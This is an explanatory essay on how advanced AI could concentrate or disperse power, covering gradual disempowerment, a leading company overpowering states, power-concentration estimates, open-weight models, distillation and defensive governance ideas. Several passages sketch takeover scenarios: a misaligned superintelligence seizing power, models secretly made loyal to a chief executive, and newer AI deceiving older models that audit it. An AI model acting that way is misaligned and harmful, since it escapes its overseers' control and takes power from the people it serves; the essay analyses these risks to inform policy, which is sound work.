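Kulveit and colleagues describe *gradual disempowerment*, a process in which people could lose influence without anyone seeking power or deliberately neglecting the public. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human workers, customers and officials to function, so they have to meet many human needs even without deliberate steering. If AI makes people unnecessary, the systems no longer have to meet those needs, and people also find it harder to steer them, because striking has no effect when nobody needs the workers.

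**The economy.** For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending now accounts for around 70%. Most people can therefore buy what they want with what they earn, which gives businesses a reason to produce it. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would reach workers, and businesses would produce for whoever had it instead. Managers might also let AI decide on investment and hiring, because companies that waited for human approval would be slower than those that didn't.

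**Culture.** Harmful ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. People may also come to rely on AI for news, advice and companionship, which would give AI more influence over what they want.

Governments could replace tax officials, police officers and soldiers with AI simply to cut costs and work faster, or because they fear falling behind other countries. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, statutes could become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand their rights.

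We might expect these systems to correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could instead make one another worse. One such cycle might go like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, and their profits rise.
2. They spend some of the profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that automation is good, much as tobacco companies spent decades defending cigarettes.
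3. The government relaxes its rules, partly because other countries are automating too.
4. Its revenue shifts from taxes on wages to taxes on AI profits, so it has less to lose by ignoring voters who object.
5. Companies meet less resistance and replace more workers.

A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could keep buying food and housing. But they would then rely for their living on a state that no longer needed them, and it could threaten to cut the payments of anyone who protested.

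People might not notice the loss, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make and share more ambitious work, but their cultures have little influence over the countries around them. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

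Catching the plotters can stop a coup, but this process would have no plotters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking warning signs, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their argument identifies real pressures, but doesn't show how strong they are. They describe the links between economy, culture and state as "agnostic to human values", meaning that these links can carry good or bad influences equally easily. For example, voters who lost their jobs could elect a government that taxed AI heavily, and its laws could then weaken the companies that had lobbied against it. We would need to know whether the good or bad influences would act faster, and the paper offers no estimate.

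Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. Most of them no longer work or serve in the army, but democracies spend heavily on them, and politicians are often afraid to cut their benefits. The vote evidently protects people whom the economy doesn't need. It may protect them less than it appears to, though, because pensioners also have the support of workers, most of whom have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. If the economy needed almost nobody, the people it didn't need would have no large group of workers to take their side.

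*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while people still did many important jobs, workers could still strike and governments would still want their taxes. Physical limits could also slow the cycle. AI runs on chips in large buildings that need land and electricity, and a government that wanted to stop it could refuse planning permission or cut the power. This only helps if the government is still willing to act, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

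Citizens will have AI as well. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that AI is already a crucial tool of repression, but that activists also use it to organise and to expose corruption. These uses matter a great deal while rulers fear public anger, but exposing a corrupt minister achieves less if the government no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

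### How a short lead could become a large one

All of this could take decades if AI improved steadily. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers what might happen if AI started improving much faster because it was doing the research. The three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If progress sped up in this way, she argues, a lead of the same few months could mean a much larger gap in capability.

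Suppose one company is three months ahead, and its rival goes through the same stages three months later. We can measure the gap between them in months of progress at the earlier pace:

gap = lead in months × speed of progress

At the earlier pace of research, a three-month lead amounts to three months' worth of progress. If research goes twice as fast, the same lead amounts to six months' worth at the earlier pace, and if it goes ten times as fast, thirty months' worth. For comparison, the best models took less than thirty months to go from solving 4.4% of a set of real programming problems in 2023 to 49% at the start of 2025, according to Drago and Laine.

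The gap would widen gradually. If the leader sped up tenfold while its rival continued at the old pace, the gap would grow by nine months' worth of progress every month, from three months' worth to thirty after three months. It would stay at thirty if the rival then sped up tenfold too. If the leader's research kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing, even if the rival reached each stage no more than three months after the leader.

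These numbers only illustrate the argument. Cotra gives none, and says the result depends heavily on how quickly AI's abilities take off.

She worries about such a gap because we will increasingly need AI to protect us from AI. Developers already use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use AI to exploit them. If one company's system became far better than all others, perhaps nothing else could defend against it, and the police and the army would have to depend on that company. If the model was loyal to the chief executive, relying on it would be like having a government full of foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten even the American military.

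The obvious solution is to keep several companies level. Cotra thinks this would be difficult to arrange, and notes that a closer race leaves developers less time to make their AI safe. She currently prefers two other measures:

- Companies would have to sell any model that they use internally to anyone who wanted to buy it.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this.

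An independent body would have to check that companies complied. The sales rule would stop executives from keeping the best AI for themselves, but it would also put dangerous hacking tools on the market unless the company made the model safe or stopped using it. The rule about obeying the law seems easier to defend, and Forethought recommends something similar. But it doesn't settle what a model should do when a court and a president disagree about what the law is.

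Rivals might also catch up more easily than the arithmetic implies. They could copy the leader's methods or hire its researchers, and 80,000 Hours notes that the feedback between AI and AI research might fizzle out quickly. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone may not produce ten times the progress. And a thirty-month lead in software doesn't give a company a thirty-month lead in building factories, so it might have an excellent design for a weapon but nowhere to make it.

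Governments may be a bigger obstacle, because they can inspect a company, break it up or take it over. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's article, wrote that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would protect the government from the company, but it could let the president and a few officials decide whom the most powerful AI obeys.

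### How likely is rule by a few?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter by an author who goes by nonplus, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

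If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions were true, this scenario would contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk, not 23. There would be other dangers if they were false. For example, superintelligent AI that didn't do what its controllers intended might take power for itself.

Most of the 23% comes from routes in which a national leader takes part. In the two most likely, a dictatorship pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with one of the top AI companies. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%. nonplus thinks such a company would struggle mainly because its own government could notice its growing power and step in.

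This reasoning seems sound, and it suggests that Cotra's company is more worrying with a president on its side than alone. The company would bring the AI, and the president would bring the army and the legal authority to remove anyone who objected. The institution meant to stop the company would then be helping it, and the public would have to rely on courts, legislators and officers who could still refuse to cooperate.

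The percentages deserve much less confidence. They combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and another careful person could easily arrive at 5% or 50%. Breaking a question into smaller guesses can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't provide evidence about how presidents or companies will behave.

Controlling the future would also take much more than seizing one government. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, and that no company earns even 1% of world GDP. Forethought replies that very rapid progress might make the leading country so dominant that whoever controlled it could control the others. Whether this happens depends on how far a lead in AI can grow before factories, chip supplies or foreign armies limit it.

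The 23% figure covers only cases with fewer than 25 people in control, so it leaves out much of what Drago, Laine and Kulveit's group fear. It would not include a world in which a few thousand owners of AI companies made all the important decisions and everyone else lived on payments the owners could withdraw.

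## What spreads AI's power more widely?

The owners of an AI company can force harsh terms on its users only if those users can't get AI elsewhere. Alternatives are becoming easier to find because prices are falling, some developers publish their models, rivals copy one another, and small models run on ordinary computers. But most of these forces spread the use of AI much further than the ability to build it.

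### Falling prices

A given level of AI ability gets cheaper as developers get the same performance from smaller models and better chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of very hard science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

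The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competitors catch up.

Other measures show a slower decline than the thirteenfold drop, which is a fall of 92%. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared models' capability with their list prices per token, the fragment of text that companies bill by. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but didn't fall in the last six months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar method on data up to October 2026 and puts the fall at 71% a year.

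These results differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that passes a fixed test, while the others follow prices across the whole market. The thirteenfold figure is therefore most relevant to people who would be happy with a model as capable as last year's. It is less useful for estimating the cost of finishing a real job, which may include failed attempts and the time a person spends checking the result. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, although the data were thin. Investors may also be subsidising some of today's low prices, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out.

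Cheap AI can come from existing suppliers. OpenAI made both models in the example above, and Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier companies have less to fear from open models because their own costs are falling too. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. So even as customers pay less for the same ability, a newcomer needs far more computing power each year to build a leading model.

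### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models give people another supplier and even let them do without one. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt.

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

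Epoch AI used a different index and found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, rather than too close to tell apart. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

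Open models are probably more than three or four months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. None of these estimates includes models that companies have not released.

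How much open models' lag matters depends on the task. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the best open models could now do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic had built its business. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a market in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. A six-month lag may not matter to an accountant, but it would matter to someone defending a bank against hackers who have newer AI.

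People are using open models heavily. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, and eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Seven of the eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter attracts people who already like to compare models, and the market for large business contracts looks much more concentrated.

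Owning a copy of a model is also less useful than it sounds, for several reasons:

- **Size.** Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 44 top-end gaming graphics cards.
- **Skill.** In Mozilla's survey of software developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools for running them. It campaigns for open technology, so this admission is fairly credible.
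- **The next version.** None of the 16 major open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so users couldn't rebuild the model from scratch. They depend on the developer to publish the next one, and it may not. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in 2023, but offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service.

Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August that it was "inherently problematic" to treat extreme concentration as the only safe path. Mike Masnick of Techdirt agreed with him about decentralisation, but called him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

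### Copying a stronger model

Developers can catch up faster through *distillation*, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train a weaker model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

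Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Distillation works best for followers, because it requires a stronger model to copy. Although it spreads AI's power, it also gives leading companies a reason to restrict the release of their best models, since rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use.

### Small models and scattered training

The best models small enough to run on a personal computer were a year or less behind the frontier in 2025, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A small model can also be useful without being near the frontier. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a mobile signal.

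Training is harder to disperse. Developers usually train a large model in one place, because thousands of chips have to exchange results every few seconds and ordinary internet connections are far too slow. A method called DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, reduces this traffic:

1. Each site starts with a full copy of the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains its copy alone for a long stretch.
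3. The sites send one another the changes they have made and combine them into an updated model.
4. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

If the sites exchanged changes every 500 steps, a training run of a million steps would need only 2,000 exchanges.

IBTimes UK's *From Centralised Data Centers to Decentralised AI Training*, by Egor Shulgin, reports that the DiLoCo training method has matched ordinary training with hundreds of times less communication between machines. Organisations such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have used similar methods to train models with billions of parameters. Shulgin co-created a network for decentralised AI, so he has an interest in its success, but he admits that every participant needs room for a full copy of the model. That is a serious obstacle for a model as large as Kimi K3. A big company could also use DiLoCo to train across its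 own data centres, which would disperse the machines but leave the company in control.

### Competition at the top

Customers can escape a bad supplier without an open model if they can switch to another closed one. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This rivalry pushes prices down and makes it harder for any one company to dictate terms. But all three companies are American, so their rivalry is less help to a foreign customer who fears the American government.

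We can't assume the competition will last. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sorts possible markets by whether models become interchangeable and whether entering the business takes a lot of capital:

| | Cheap to enter | Expensive to enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable models** | Many suppliers, as with medicines after their patents expire | A few giant suppliers, as with crude oil |
| **Distinct models** | Many specialists, each leading in its own niche | Big technology companies dominate |

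Gahntz thinks the outcome is still open. On current evidence, the AI market seems closest to the oil market, since several companies sell similar models but training a new one takes more and more compute.

Low prices could eventually reduce competition. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that token prices fell sharply in the months before October 2026. Cheaper tokens help customers but could ruin weaker suppliers. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that after a crash like those that followed the railway booms, dominant companies could absorb failed rivals unless regulators act first.

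### Working alternatives

For the Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study AI projects outside the dominant companies. They mapped nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards by the layer of the industry each belongs to. They included three case studies written by the builders, one of them from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain.

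Mozilla's report found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist at all the other layers of the AI stack. It concluded that concentration need not be permanent, and that the alternatives can succeed without matching frontier models. One of its examples is a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Another is a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

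The study's finding about chips and training is particularly credible because the centre presumably wanted to find alternatives there too. Its finding about the other layers is weaker than it sounds, because thirty systems that work well could still serve fewer people in total than one popular chatbot, and an alternative that runs on rented Nvidia chips still depends on one of the concentrated layers.

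### From mainframes to personal computers

People who expect AI to disperse often compare it with the history of computing. Early mainframes filled rooms, and people used them through terminals that could do almost nothing on their own. Cheap microprocessors then made desktop computers possible. In *How AI’s future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) thinks AI may be near a similar turning point. Phones and laptops increasingly contain chips designed to run AI, small models are improving, and a device can draw on its owner's files without sending them to a data centre.

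The comparison works fairly well for using AI, but not for making it. Someone who bought a personal computer in 1985 owned a complete machine and didn't need a mainframe to improve it. Ahn accepts that companies will still train the core models centrally, so the owner of a personal AI would depend on those companies for every major improvement.

The personal computer also dispersed control only briefly. Many companies made the machines, but nearly all of them needed Microsoft's operating system because most software ran on it. An American court found in 1999 that Microsoft had a monopoly. The web later weakened Microsoft's position, but a few companies came to dominate search, social networks and app stores. In each case, people kept their own computers while control moved to the companies that ran the software and services they all relied on.

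Similarly, a handful of companies may already be gaining control of the places where people find and pay for open models, even if there are thousands of free models. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a popular site for downloading open models. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter.

### How quickly do organisations adopt AI?

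Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use them. The last stage is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took decades. A hospital that buys an AI system likewise has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no company could quickly turn a sudden lead in AI into control over society.

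They later stressed that "normal" didn't mean minor or predictable. Their argument can therefore hold even if technical progress is rapid, provided that adoption stays slow. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of their attempts. But when Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, it concluded that they couldn't yet replace its staff.

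AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Most office workers already have the computers and internet connections they need for it, and AI can help write the software that connects it to a company's systems. More than a billion people started using it within a few years. But using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around AI, and power depends more on that kind of reorganisation.

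AI adoption can be slow and still be unequal. In 2025, 55% of large companies in the European Union used AI, compared with 17% of small ones, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "global north" used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with 14% in the "global south". Large companies can afford specialists to reorganise their work, so they may gain the most even if everyone can buy the same model at the same price.

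### Why access isn't the same as power

A person can use AI every day and have no more power than before. One reason is that users depend on suppliers who can change the terms. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value flows to the American developers and cloud companies they rely on.

Another reason is that gains can cancel out. A job applicant who uses AI to improve her letter has a better chance, but if all hundred applicants do it, there is still only one job. Many benefits of AI don't cancel out. A farmer who saves his cassava crop loses nothing when his neighbour saves hers. But a person's power over others also depends on what those others have.

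Equal access to AI can change the balance of power between people who start out unequal. Suppose we score legal help out of 100, and a landlord with lawyers scores 80 while his tenant, who can't afford a lawyer, scores 10. If AI raises the landlord's score to 90 and the tenant's to 70, the gap shrinks from 70 points to 20. But a landlord with thousands of flats could run thousands of copies of the model at once, and having the same model doesn't give a tenant much protection against someone with far more compute.

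### The case for wide access

There are good reasons to think that wide access to AI limits the power of those at the top, even if it doesn't make everyone equal. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but fears that a few private companies are starting to decide who may work at the frontier and what they may study. Widely available models could also help criminals and terrorists, which is a separate dispute.

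**People who can leave an AI provider are harder to exploit.** The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares using open-weight models to owning rather than renting. A newspaper that runs its own model can keep working after it annoys an AI company, and a country that runs its own is safer from a foreign export ban.

Open models can give bargaining power even to customers who never use them. Suppose a hospital uses a closed model and values its better quality at $200,000 a year. Running an open model instead would cost $600,000 a year, plus $150,000 a year to cover the cost of switching. The hospital will stay with the closed model only while the price is below $950,000 a year. Without the open model, the supplier could charge almost as much as AI is worth to the hospital, which might be $5 million. If open models fell further behind,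 the closed model's extra quality would be worth more and the supplier could raise its price.

**AI can help people check those in authority.** Journalists, auditors and opposition parties can use it to search thousands of government contracts for signs of corruption. They don't need the best model for this, but they need one that the government can't switch off or monitor. Researchers can also examine an open model's inner workings without asking anyone's permission. But an older model would be much less useful for checking the newest AI, which might be able to deceive it.

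Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, as quoted in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, argues that if a wide range of independent institutions used AI, its developers would have to "satisfy many masters". It accepts that a few companies could still control the most powerful models. Customers have influence only while a company wants their business. If the company could earn more by using its best model itself than by selling it, their threats to leave would have little effect.

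## Is concentrated or widely spread AI more dangerous?

Wide access to AI protects people from the companies that make it, but it also gives more people dangerous abilities. Someone with a grudge and a very capable model might do damage that once required an army or a state laboratory. Some researchers therefore want a few accountable bodies to control the most powerful AI, while others think those bodies would be the greater danger.

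### The case for central control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one by luck, and we cannot un-invent a technology once we have it.

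His main example is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have the bomb. He imagines that anyone could instead build one from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist who discovered this couldn't keep it secret for long, because others would work it out, and explaining why they should stop would reveal it. Governments might close physics departments or confiscate glass, but a few people would still destroy cities for money, revenge or curiosity.

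Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with three features:

- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

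Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction might cut the risk from a weapon that is easy to make by only 5 or 10%. We don't know whether a disaster would take one such person, a thousand or a million, so he treats the number needed as about equally likely to fall within each tenfold step. Halving the number of such people lowers it by about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2), which is a tenth of the range if the range covers three steps and a twentieth if it covers six. The risk falls by about the same fraction.

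This leaves much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Building it only after a clear threat appears could be too late, because it would take years to set up and the threat might come without warning.

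Bostrom doesn't recommend the Panopticon, and he leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, since a regime with a terrible ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. His argument is a reason for central control that we still have to weigh against the objections. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

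Having fewer actors doesn't remove every danger on Bostrom's list. In one of his scenarios, a new weapon gives a great advantage to whichever state strikes first. Two states are enough to start such a war, and he notes that tighter control within states could make conflict between them worse.

### Five actors or five hundred

A simple calculation shows why the number of actors matters. If each of *n* actors has a chance *p* of causing a disaster over some period, the chance that at least one of them does so is

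risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, five actors give a risk of about 5%. Sixty-nine actors give 50%, and five hundred give 99%.

These results assume that all actors are alike, but giving a model to 495 more militias would be more dangerous than giving it to 495 more hospitals. The formula also assumes that actors fail independently. If five hundred companies ran the same model with the same hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of a disaster would stay at 1%, but any disaster would happen in five hundred places at once.

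The most important assumption is that nobody can stop an attempt. If defences blocked 90% of attempts, each actor's chance would fall to 0.1%, and five hundred actors would give a risk of 39%. If defences blocked 99%, the risk would be about 5%, the same as for five actors facing no defences.

People who fear central control make a different calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who controls very powerful AI has a 10% chance of trying to seize power with it. If there is a single controller whom nobody can stop, the risk of a takeover is 10%. With five equal rivals, the chance that at least one tries rises to 41%, but if each of the other four has an even chance of stopping the attempt, it succeeds only when all four fail, or one time in sixteen. The overall risk is then about 3%. The risk from a single controller also grows over time, because a 1% chance of abuse each year becomes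 63% over a century.

Whether having more actors makes us safer or less safe depends on whether they can stop one another. Rivals can expose a plot or refuse to obey a usurper, but they can't recall a virus after somebody has released it. The case for central control is therefore strongest for a few specific abilities, such as designing pathogens, where one successful attack is enough and defence is slow. The case is much weaker for AI in general, because whoever controlled all of it would have no rival able to stop them.

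### Defence without a central defender

If better defences can make five hundred actors as safe as five, we could try to build those defences instead of reducing the number of actors. This is the idea behind *d/acc* ("decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), which Vitalik Buterin (2025) describes as speeding up technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, so he has a professional interest in decentralised technology.

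An air filter, for example, protects the people in a building from a new virus without anyone having to monitor them, no matter who released the virus. Buterin also hopes for pocket devices that detect viruses in a breath, vaccine recipes that any modern clinic could follow, and more secure software. Bostrom likewise wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, but he doesn't require the protective ones to work without a central authority.

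Buterin explains the three parts of d/acc by asking what happens without each of them:

- **Without defence,** wide access leaves everyone exposed to attack, until either a catastrophe happens or somebody offers protection and stays in charge for good.
- **Without decentralisation,** the centre can itself be the source of the danger. Buterin notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.
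- **Without acceleration,** people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

The objection Buterin takes most seriously is that there may not be enough time. Air filters and secure software might take decades to spread, but some researchers expected AI to match people within about three years and to far surpass them three years after that. His first answer is legal liability for those who use, host or develop AI. He would extend it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give companies everywhere a reason to secure their machines.

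If that weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a permit every week. This is a narrow form of central control. Because the permit would cover every chip or none, any one body could stop everybody's chips, but it couldn't switch off a rival's while keeping its own running.

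Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Liability doesn't solve this problem, because governments usually exempt militaries from safety laws. The weekly permit would cover them only if they used the same chips and couldn't remove the lock.

### Decentralisation within limits

Decentralised AI would still need somebody to set liability rules and security standards. Alex Chalmers, writing for the Cosmos Institute, argues that decentralisation fails without institutions to do such work. He criticises an anarchist tradition that would hand AI to self-governing communities, because it often doesn't say which community should decide or how to stop a small organised group from dominating the meetings. Somebody would also need to pay for the computers and settle disputes between communities.

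Chalmers prefers to divide authority among many institutions, none of which controls everything. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. The arrangements that lasted tended to be run by their users, who noticed rule-breaking as they worked. These arrangements also had several overlapping checks, so one failure didn't bring down the whole system.

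Near Valencia, Spain, farmers' associations divide the water within each canal. A tribunal above them, which has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries, settles disputes between the associations. In AI, the lower level might include a medical board that refuses to certify clinics using unsafe tools, or an insurer that charges those clinics more. The upper level would be governments, which would have to handle a few problems, such as the theft of a frontier model or a model reaching a dangerous level of ability.

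One reader objected that professions have their own interests. Taxi drivers, for example, might call self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs. The comparison with fishing and farming is also limited, because a farmer who breaks the water rules has to live beside the neighbours he cheated, whereas a criminal using AI may never meet his victims. Ostrom's methods seem well suited to governing careless hospitals but badly suited to governing the people Bostrom worries about, so a great deal depends on the upper level.

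### A state that is neither too weak nor too strong

Chalmers needs governments strong enough to enforce limits but not strong enough to ignore them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call this middle ground the "narrow corridor". It lies between the *absent Leviathan*, a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, and the *despotic Leviathan*, a state so strong that it crushes society. States and citizens both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays free only while each can resist the other.

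In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a country out of the corridor on either side. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of decision-making.

AI could push a society towards despotism by watching every street camera continuously and catching every minor offence. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them completely. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police officers use their judgement about when to punish them. If AI also replaced the officials who make such judgements, a few people at the top could control how the law applied to everyone.

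Widely spread AI could lead to disorder. Citizens and companies could use it to hide money or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents could do more business than any government agency could track. If these tools spread faster outside government than within it, the state might lose its ability to collect taxes or protect elections.

Bullock and his co-authors recommend privacy technology that lets an official check one fact without seeing everything else. The same technology could let a shop confirm that a customer is over 18 without learning her name. They also want people to remain responsible for decisions that AI helps make, and governments to test new institutions on a small scale before a crisis.

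The corridor is a useful reminder that weakening a government doesn't necessarily make people freer. But Bullock and colleagues give no way to measure where a country stands in it, so both sides of an argument about surveillance can say they are defending the corridor. A government could also fail in both directions at once, seeing everything its ordinary citizens do but still unable to stop skilled hackers.

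### One Western project or several?

The same question arises for AI development itself. Some people want to merge the West's leading AI companies into one government-backed project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one project with several on three points.

**Racing.** Merging Western AI projects would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. But regulation could also slow that race, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and politicians who had justified the Western merger as a way to beat China would find it hard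 to pause.

A single AI project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best AI to others. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

A single merged AI project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to keep models away from criminals than from China, which has the skill and motivation to keep trying.

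Their best guess, though they stress that they are very unsure, is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They could be wrong if governments can't secure several projects at once, or if the danger of AI taking power is much greater than they believe. They put the risk of doom from AI with the wrong goals at under 10%, and somebody who put it at 50% might reasonably accept more concentration to reduce it.

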